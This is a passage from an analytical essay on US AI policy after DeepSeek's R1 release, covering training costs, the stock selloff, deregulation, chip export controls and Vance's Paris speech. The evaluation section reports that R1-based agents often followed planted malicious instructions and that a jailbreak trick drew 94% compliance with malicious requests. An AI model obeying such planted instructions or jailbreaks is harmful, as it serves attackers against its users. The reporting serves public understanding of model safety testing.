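| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

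DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing o1 and R1 side by side. But by January 24, users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, had put R1 level with o1 at the top of the style-adjusted ranking.

News reports repeated that DeepSeek had done all this for less than $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and it also left out the cost of buying chips. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, and others wrongly reported it as the cost of R1. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* put the extra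 training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, but nobody outside the company had that figure in January 2025.

DeepSeek's total spending is much less certain. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, written at Stanford, Mok estimated that the 10,000 older Nvidia chips the company had reportedly bought would alone have cost close to $80 million. He also cited unnamed experts who told Reuters that the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion. He found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's own figure, but thought the company had chosen the accounting that made it look most economical.

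The narrow claim is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict the computation that a model of V3's size should need and arrived at about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported honestly, but it suggests that V3 followed the usual relation between computation and performance. Its training was still efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took eleven times as many chip-hours (30.84 million) on better chips and performed about as well or worse.

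### Why Washington was surprised

American officials had assumed that the best models needed enormous computing budgets, which American companies could afford and which export controls would deny to China. In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan described this assumption as the conventional wisdom that R1 called into question. Whether the controls had failed is a separate dispute. R1's open weights made the release worse from Washington's point of view, since developers everywhere could now build on a Chinese model and no government could recall it.

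OpenAI had contributed to the surprise. The Washington Times (2025) reported an account by Katrina Mulligan, who handled the company's relations with national security officials. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later. Mulligan said they had not expected that the first laboratory to do so would be Chinese.

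So OpenAI had estimated the length of its lead quite accurately. The surprise was that a Chinese company came second, because officials had assumed the lead was over other American companies. After R1 appeared, Sacks gave a very similar estimate of the country's lead over China. In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he called R1 basically comparable to o1, which had come out about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months.

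For some people in Washington, DeepSeek confirmed a view they already held. The Washington Times noted that in 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

### The markets on January 27 and 28

V3's cost had been public since December, and the markets had not panicked. By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and investors sold. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, gave the day's figures:

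- Nvidia fell almost 17% and lost $593 billion in value, more than double the previous one-day record for any company on Wall Street.
- The Nasdaq index fell 3.1%, and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020.
- Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes of demand from data centres, fell 28.3%. Microsoft lost only 2.1%.

On Tuesday Nvidia rose 8.9% and the Nasdaq 2%, according to The Star's *Nasdaq ends higher, tech shares recover from sell-off* (2025). Because the rise started from a lower price, it recovered only a little over two-fifths of Nvidia's loss and left the shares about 10% below Friday's close.

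During the crash, investors sold shares in the companies that supply chips and electricity, because cheap training might mean less demand for both. That pattern points to a narrower worry than the national alarm people later saw in the crash. A fund manager who expected American AI companies to spend less had a good reason to sell Nvidia, whatever he thought about the balance of power with China.

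### Trump's wake-up call and Sacks's vindication

Trump told House Republicans in Florida that Monday evening that DeepSeek was "a wake-up call for our industries" and a reason to be "laser-focused on competing to win", The Hill reported. He also called it "very much a positive development", because companies might reach the same result without "spending billions and billions". Mok thought the political response was "rather subdued" compared with the market's.

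Trump brought up the revocation in the same speech. The Daily Wire's *'Should Be A Wake-Up Call'* quotes him calling Biden's rules "destructive" and saying that removing them would let AI companies concentrate on their work again. When he first promised to cancel the order, in Iowa in 2023, he had talked about censorship.

Trump also threatened tariffs of up to 100% on foreign chips, including those from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that this was in "clear tension" with the drive to build data centres, because it would make them far more expensive. Trump plainly cared about beating China, but he would hardly have proposed a tax on AI's main input that day if he had put the AI race above everything else. He weighed it against other goals, such as bringing factories home.

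Sacks went further than Trump, claiming that R1 had vindicated the revocation. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes his own answer to whether China would restrict its companies as Biden had: "(Obviously not.)"

Sacks's argument has two weaknesses. First, China did regulate its AI companies. Meyer pointed out that it had recently adopted extensive safety rules, and Mok that Chinese companies must carry out security reviews and get approval before they launch a product. Sacks could fairly reply that these rules are largely about political content, including respect for "core socialist values", and are not equivalent to Biden's reporting requirement. But China still required a form of approval before launch, which America has never done. Second, OpenAI released o1 while Biden's order was in force, and by Sacks's own account it was months ahead,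 so R1 is poor evidence that the order had slowed anyone down.

Sacks was citing a new event to support a decision already made. DeepSeek was useful to the administration because it supplied a more widely acceptable reason than censorship. The Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China* similarly gave China as the motive in its title but a fulfilled campaign pledge in its text.

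It does not show what Sacks believed on January 19. He may have thought for years that safety rules would help China and taken R1 as confirmation, in which case his post stated a real reason late. It also does not show how much DeepSeek influenced later decisions, since a justification offered after one decision can be a cause of the next.

In July 2026 Sacks cited Kimi K3, another capable open-weight model from China, as a warning against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) read this as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed five weeks earlier that the government be able to block the release of models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks was arguing against a specific measure that nobody had yet adopted or rejected, so this is better evidence that the rivalry shapes his position than anything he wrote about R1, though it covers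 only one adviser.

### Congress turned on DeepSeek

Legislators reacted mostly by trying to keep Chinese AI out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, with heavy fines and prison for violations. In the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. Mok reported that the House's administrative office had already told congressional staff they were not authorised to use DeepSeek.

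In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, altering answers to suit the Chinese government, and probably copying the abilities of American models by training on their output. It also said the company appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, including types under export restrictions, and called for tighter controls. On the copying charge, DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not put them there on purpose.

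None of these proposals would have relaxed a rule on American developers. The committee and the bills' sponsors treated a Chinese model as a security threat and asked for more government control through bans and export enforcement. This framing is about competitiveness, but it does not by itself lead to deregulation at home.

Lobbyists and policy analysts supplied that step. Shortly after the Paris summit in February, the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* told the left to give up the "fear-based rhetoric" of Biden's AI documents because it undermined the culture needed to counter China. A single paragraph contains both the race argument and the complaint about alarmism, so the competition and backlash explanations are hard to separate here. But the rhetoric it quotes comes from Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and concerns systems that are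 "unsafe, ineffective, or biased". The institute was objecting to talk of discrimination and faulty algorithms, and it did not mention extinction. It also told conservatives to stop attacking large technology companies and to soften their line on skilled immigration, for the same reason.

### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the crash. He was comparing it to October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit and Americans feared they had fallen behind. But he also welcomed the release, calling R1 "a profound gift to the world" in another post.

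Atalan rejected the comparison with Sputnik on technical grounds. DeepSeek depended on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help. Chinese and American developers also read each other's research and use each other's open software, while the two superpowers had worked in secrecy. And launching the first satellite was a single achievement, whereas AI models replace one another every few months. Atalan still thought the gap was narrower than people had assumed, and warned that a later Chinese advance could justify the comparison if Washington did not invest more and rethink its export controls.

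This is convincing about the technology, although a government can still act on a mistaken comparison. The political effect is better judged by what the government did next. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education. The nearest equivalent in early 2025 was Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion data-centre project, but Trump had announced it the week before the crash. The analysts Meyer consulted on January 28 expected DeepSeek to bring more investment and continued export controls. They did not predict the end of federal safety rules, perhaps because Trump had just revoked the main one.

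### Did policy language change?

If the DeepSeek release displaced safety, members of Congress should have talked more about China and less about safety after January 2025 than before. Nobody appears to have done a sound count to test this. A useful count would cover the same committees for about a year before and after the release, and would separate hearings on AI from hearings on China. It would also have to account for the election, because Republicans took over the Senate and the White House in the same month as the release. A rise in talk about China could otherwise reflect the change in who ran the hearings.

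The available evidence is informed opinion. *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release*, published by the centre-left think tank Third Way on February 10, 2025, predicted that the bipartisan consensus for guardrails "may suffer" and that ethics and regulation could end up "on the cutting room floor". It gave as reasons both the US–China rivalry and the influence of Vance's advisers and Andreessen.

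US politicians were already calling for national leadership in AI before DeepSeek released R1. R Street quotes a bipartisan House task force, which concluded in late 2024 that the country must "safeguard our current leadership position" in AI, and an earlier Senate group led by the Democrat Chuck Schumer, which wanted America to stay at the forefront. Counting such phrases only after the release could therefore credit R1 with language that was already in use.

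Companies' comments on the planned AI Action Plan have the same limitation, because the White House asked for them in February 2025, after the crash, and there is no earlier set to compare them with. The more than 10,000 comments it received do show how companies used DeepSeek to argue for policies they wanted. OpenAI wrote on March 13 that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield developers from state AI laws, and for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, warning that Chinese developers would face no such limits.

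OpenAI and Anthropic each drew conclusions from R1 that matched what they had already wanted. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 the summer before, so its dislike of state safety rules was older than R1. DeepSeek gave it a new and vivid argument against them, much as it had given Sacks one for his own position. Anthropic, which was just as worried about China, asked the government in the same month to keep the AI Safety Institute's testing capacity and tighten chip controls.

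### A reason for government testing

The DeepSeek release also gave a new argument to people who wanted models tested. Within days, private security firms reported problems. According to Mok, Palo Alto Networks found R1's safeguards relatively easy to bypass, and Enkrypt AI found R1 four times more likely than o1 to write malware and other insecure code. Atalan asked the Trump administration to invest in programmes that evaluate models for bias, and used DeepSeek's answers about China as his example.

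In the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that attackers can trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It adds that anyone who can download a model can train the protections out of it. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's.

The federal government published its own tests on September 30, 2025. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, CAISI reported these results:

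- **Ability.** The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- **Hijacking.** Agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
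- **Jailbreaks.** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Censorship.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

The evaluation has some weaknesses. CAISI tested the model weights without the extra filter that DeepSeek adds to its own service. The results therefore apply to companies that host the model themselves, but the 94% may overstate the danger to users of DeepSeek's app, because DeepSeek says the filter raises safety considerably. The cost comparison used American models released months after R1, so it does not contradict the claim that R1 was startlingly cheap in January. CAISI also belongs to a department whose head, Howard Lutnick, was promoting American AI abroad. He presented the results as proof that relying on foreign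 AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", using them to sell American AI as well as to warn about safety.

That motive doesn't make the measurements wrong. AISI's testers would have measured resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking under Biden too, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for presentation to explain. In this case, rivalry with China gave a government that had dropped the word "safety" a reason to fund safety tests and publish results in which stronger safeguards counted as an American advantage. That reason didn't extend to requiring anything of American developers, whose models served as the standard of comparison.

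## Do chip export controls fit the claim that rivalry displaced safety?

Export controls are the part of AI policy aimed most directly at China, so they can help test the claim that rivalry displaced safety. If fear of losing to China made Washington drop its safety rules, the same fear should have kept it strict about selling China the chips AI depends on. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China while also introducing safety rules. Trump's officials cut the safety rules and later approved the sale of better chips to China than Biden had allowed.

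### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. It decides which chips they cover mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip has a high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area).

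A company that wants to sell a covered chip in China must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, but may approve many under case-by-case review. The US government can therefore loosen the controls a great deal without changing the list of chips they cover.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so an ordinary export rule would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule does, by extending US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A covered chip stays covered when a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

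### Strict controls and safety rules under Biden

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted America to stay several generations ahead of China in chips and AI. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes his "small yard, high fence" strategy of strong protection for a few critical technologies. BIS applied it to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on October 7, 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls these export controls the biggest change in decades to US policy on technology exports to China.

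The first version covered only chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result in China as the H800. BIS closed this gap on October 17, 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rule replaced connection speed with performance density and required companies to notify BIS before selling some chips that fell just under the limit. The rule also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. BIS said both rounds were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

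That revision tightened the Biden administration's main measure against China. Thirteen days later, Biden signed the administration's main safety rule, an order that made AI companies report their safety tests.

The Biden administration kept expanding the controls until it left office. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule on foreign-made goods. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers, with few limits on close allies, quotas for a large middle group and a continued bar on China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

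The Diffusion Rule also placed the first export controls on AI model weights. They applied to unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that Biden's order had set for its reporting requirement. His officials seem to have thought that the models they should keep from China were also the ones that should be tested for danger.

Biden's officials stressed the rivalry at least as much in private as in public. Their conversations with Axios reporters all came back to China, and the reporters wrote, as quoted by Transformer, that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch" and that nothing else mattered. These are the reporters' words, and officials about to leave office have some reason to sound tough on China. But even if the account is only roughly right, the officials were preoccupied with the race.

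The same officials negotiated with China about AI's dangers, so "nothing else mattered" can't be literally true. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. With three days left in office, Sullivan raised safety and rivalry together when he called the reporters behind Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) to warn that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed.

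So strong rivalry was not enough to prevent safety rules in 2023 and 2024. A defender of the competition explanation could reply that Biden's officials accepted safety rules only because they thought America was well ahead, and that DeepSeek ended this confidence. This reply has some merit, because a government that is slowing its rival has more time to test its own models, which may be one reason the two policies went together. But officials who thought their lead was comfortable would probably not have tightened the chip rules every year, and Trump revoked the reporting duty before R1 could have shaken anyone's confidence.

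### Trump's reversals

Trump's government moved in both directions:

| Date | Decision | China's access to computing power |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 to China | Less |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | More, through data centres abroad |
| July 2025 | Trump lets H20 sales resume | More |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | More |
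| January 2026 | BIS drops its presumption of denial for the H200 | More |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips | Less |

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits. It is far from the company's best chip, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that it is very good at inference, the work of running a model after training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied Trump to lift the block, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if it had none. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term, who were among those who feared China most, called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

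Officials who supported looser controls were also concerned about China's military. In early June 2025, another *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios quoted David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, saying that drones and robots would make up the armies of the future. The column called fear of Chinese supremacy in AI a "rare belief" that Trump and Biden shared. The H20 was back on sale about six weeks later.

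The H200 was a larger concession. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits. Trump announced the sales after reaching an agreement with Xi, and the US government was to take 25% of the proceeds. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January:

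- Exports could not reduce the supply of chips to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Two news reports raise doubts about how hard his department tried to enforce the conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter.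 According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is not known whether the department adopted any of the edits.

From December 2025 through May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to figures the same committee released. That is more than four hundred times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. But many of the chips didn't arrive, partly because China's government held them back. In May Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that the ten approved companies had received none. Beijing wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips. It also reportedly feared that the H200s, which had to pass through US territory so that Washington could collect its share, might contain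 hidden vulnerabilities.

Some deliveries followed, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related chips for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but did not explain why. So for much of the year, Beijing did more than Washington to limit the number of H200s in China.

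If fear of China alone explained US policy, the government would have eased rules for American developers and kept chip controls at least as tight as Biden's. Instead, the H200 licences offered Chinese developers the input they were shortest of. Biden's reporting duty required a few large companies to disclose information and spend some staff time on it. A government that rejected that duty because of China should have found the H200 licences much harder to accept, unless it had a different idea of what winning meant.

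### Winning by selling

Trump's advisers had a different idea. Sacks said America would win the AI race if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the set of products an AI service depends on, from chips and data storage to models.

The argument starts from doubt that AGI is close. According to Transformer, many of Biden's officials had come to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it could dominate the others permanently. If so, denying China chips for even a few years could decide the contest. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". On this view, if AGI isn't imminent, the contest is over market share. Customers who build on American chips and software find it expensive to switch, and their purchases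 pay for the next generation. A ban gives those sales to Chinese chipmakers and helps them improve.

On this view, safety rules and chip controls both make it harder for American companies to sell to the world. It therefore looks consistent that the administration cut domestic rules to help companies build faster and loosened export rules to help them sell more. Lutnick applied the argument to China when he told CNBC that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so offended that they told developers not to buy the H20. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, made the case more diplomatically to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, saying that America must win the global AI competition and is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

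This reply explains the end of the Diffusion Rule well. Biden's rule made it harder for friendly countries to buy American chips, which would be a mistake if the goal were to maximise American market share. The reply also fits the doubts about containment that grew after DeepSeek. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek had either innovated without America's best chips or obtained them illegally, and that the controls had failed in both cases.

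But the strategy of selling to China came too late to explain the start of the turn. Phenomenal World notes that when the White House asked for comments on its Action Plan in early 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should have leading American AI hardware. In April the administration blocked even the H20. The arguments for selling to China won only in the summer, months after Trump had revoked Biden's AI order. The Action Plan of July 2025 contained both ideas. It promoted exports of the American stack and promised to stop adversaries from using American innovations "to their own ends".

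There were also other motives for allowing the sales. Nvidia stood to earn billions from them, the US Treasury was to receive a quarter of the H200 proceeds, and Trump was negotiating with Xi about trade. Sacks and Lutnick may still have been sincere about the stack, but the administration might have allowed the sales without their theory.

The competition explanation has a more basic problem. If fear of China led Biden's officials to restrict chip sales and Trump's to allow them, that fear doesn't determine the policy. The decisive difference was in what each group believed about AGI, regulation and how China would respond. A defender can fairly answer that every motive works through beliefs, and that rivalry still drove both governments. That makes rivalry a contributing cause, but it doesn't show that rivalry would have displaced safety by itself, because the explanation also depends on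 officials holding a particular theory of how to win.

Even the theory doesn't require ending safety rules. CAISI had presented American models' stronger safeguards as a reason to choose them over DeepSeek's, so a government determined to sell the American AI stack could have treated mandatory testing as quality control.

### The tightening of November 2026

The administration did not keep to the strategy. The end of the Diffusion Rule had left a gap in the controls, because Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers of advanced American chips as demand in China fell. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress,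 a Washington think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

In November 2026, eighteen months after the decision not to enforce Biden's rule, BIS formally rescinded it and replaced it with a narrower one. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP in total, roughly the capacity of 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much must get a licence within 90 days to continue. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also requires a licence, though American-owned buyers there can avoid the requirement by reporting monthly.

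This rule is hard to explain by the stack strategy. Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia were paying for American technology and growing dependent on it, which is what Lutnick had said he wanted. Fear of China alone doesn't easily explain the rule either, since a government driven mainly by that fear would not have left a quarter of China's computing supply unrestricted for a year and a half. Division within the government is a better explanation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS's own announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and interprets this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue it at all.

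Allegations that American technology was being diverted to China added to the pressure. In March, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of it. By November, the government was also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, had sent some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that he had not believed the company was diverting chips.

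By early December 2026 the controls were a compromise:

- Nvidia's leading chips remained closed to China. In The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*, Trump says that China should not have Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200.
- The H200 was still legal to sell with a licence, although Nvidia had stopped shipping it.
- Chinese companies needed American permission to rent large amounts of computing power abroad.

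Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed content with the existing controls. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) quotes him as saying "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Congress might go further. Reuters reported that the annual defence bill could include the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Nvidia opposed the act. But the executive was also trying to preserve better relations with Beijing, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test those relations.

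### Why people worried about AI risk supported the controls

Some of the people who shaped Biden's chip policy came to it through concern about extreme risk. Transformer, drawing on a WIRED report, attributes the main work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, a former existential-risk researcher, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, another think tank, and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

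This alliance makes sense if AGI may come soon. A technology that could give one country lasting dominance is dangerous to build carelessly and to lose to an enemy. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement, proposed an "entente strategy". Democracies would advance quickly together and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they joined. That year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply.

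DeepSeek's R1 cast doubt on this position because it seemed to show that China could keep up without the best chips. Within days of the market crash, Amodei (2025) argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many claims about the threat to American leadership were greatly overstated, and that the release had strengthened the case for controls.

He argued on economic grounds. The cost of reaching any given level of ability had been falling for years as developers improved their methods, and V3 was roughly in line with that trend, but this time a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving. Developers don't usually keep such savings, because a more capable model is worth so much that they spend the money on training one. Greater efficiency therefore makes each chip more useful, and the side with more chips still gains more.

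Amodei expected that building AI better than nearly all humans at nearly everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might devote more of its effort to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time, and might then use AI to improve AI and make the lead last. He argued that export controls, unlike DeepSeek's efficiency, could determine which of these happened.

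A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned to reason without being shown examples. If R1-Zero was a real research advance, V3's place on a cost curve doesn't fully describe what DeepSeek achieved. Amodei also had a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

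RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson*, published on February 5, 2025, also concluded that America needed smarter export controls. Varun Krovi's support for chip controls that month looks like an adaptation to a new mood, since the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had named no country. Amodei's support doesn't look like one, because he had argued for controls since 2024 and had published another version of the argument a few weeks before R1's release.

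### Objections to the alliance

Some critics think the controls hurt the people they are supposed to help. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity has pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress while costing American companies sales. If this is right, safety advocates supported a policy that shortened the time available for safety work.

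DeepSeek is weak evidence for that conclusion, and for Phenomenal World's claim that the controls had failed either way. The company trained V3 on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed, and the revision that stopped their sale was little more than a year old when V3 appeared. Controls can also slow a rival without stopping it. But Brookings' point about incentives does not depend on DeepSeek alone, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese chipmakers and engineers would have improved if Nvidia had been free to sell to China throughout.

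Other critics worry that the language of rivalry harms cooperation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind Transformer's article, calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

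Officials can also use the language of safety to promote rivalry. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for cooperation on AI regulation, Bessent responded that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. Sullivan's record suggests that officials can restrict a rival's access to chips and still negotiate with it about shared dangers, and Bessent was expected to lead talks with China at the time. But people who support controls because powerful AI is dangerous have little influence over whether officials remember that reason.

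The alliance gave safety advocates little protection in 2025. Amodei wanted tight chip controls together with government testing of American models. A government that cared only about beating China could have adopted the controls and ignored the testing. Trump's officials kept testing voluntary, and by that summer they were also loosening the controls.

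## What reasons did Vance give in Paris?

On February 11, 2025, fifteen days after the market crash, Vice President JD Vance spoke for a quarter of an hour at an international AI summit in Paris. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, called it his first major policy speech since taking office. Trump's order on AI dominance, signed less than three weeks earlier, gave few reasons, so the speech is the fullest early account of why the administration wanted to talk about something other than safety.

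In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance names neither China nor DeepSeek, and he never uses the word "race". Yet DeepSeek executives attended the summit, Deseret News (2025) reported, as did a Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, who spoke for Xi Jinping. Trump and Sacks had also already cited DeepSeek by name while defending the end of Biden's rules.

### The speech by argument

Vance announced four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the US the "partner of choice" for other countries, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He also covered several other topics. The table shows each argument's rough share of the transcript's 2,364 words, with each sentence counted under the argument it mainly serves.

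| Argument | Share of words | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 16% | AI will make workers more productive and will not replace them |
| European and other foreign rules | 12% | Foreign governments are burdening American companies |
| Energy and building | 12% | AI needs power plants and factories |
| Authoritarian governments | 10% | Hostile regimes steal AI and misuse it |
| Regulation in general | 9% | Heavy rules would stop a young industry from growing |
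| American leadership | 9% | The US leads in AI and intends to stay ahead |
| Bias and censorship | 8% | AI must not push an ideology or restrict speech |
| Incumbents | 4% | Big companies ask for safety rules that benefit them |
| Greetings, closing story, general remarks | 21% | |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding, and another reader would classify some passages differently, changing some shares by a few points. The longest passage that was hard to classify is about a hundred words on the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that Vance attacked for policing "so-called misinformation". Counting it as censorship would raise censorship's share to 12% and cut the share for foreign rules to about 7%.

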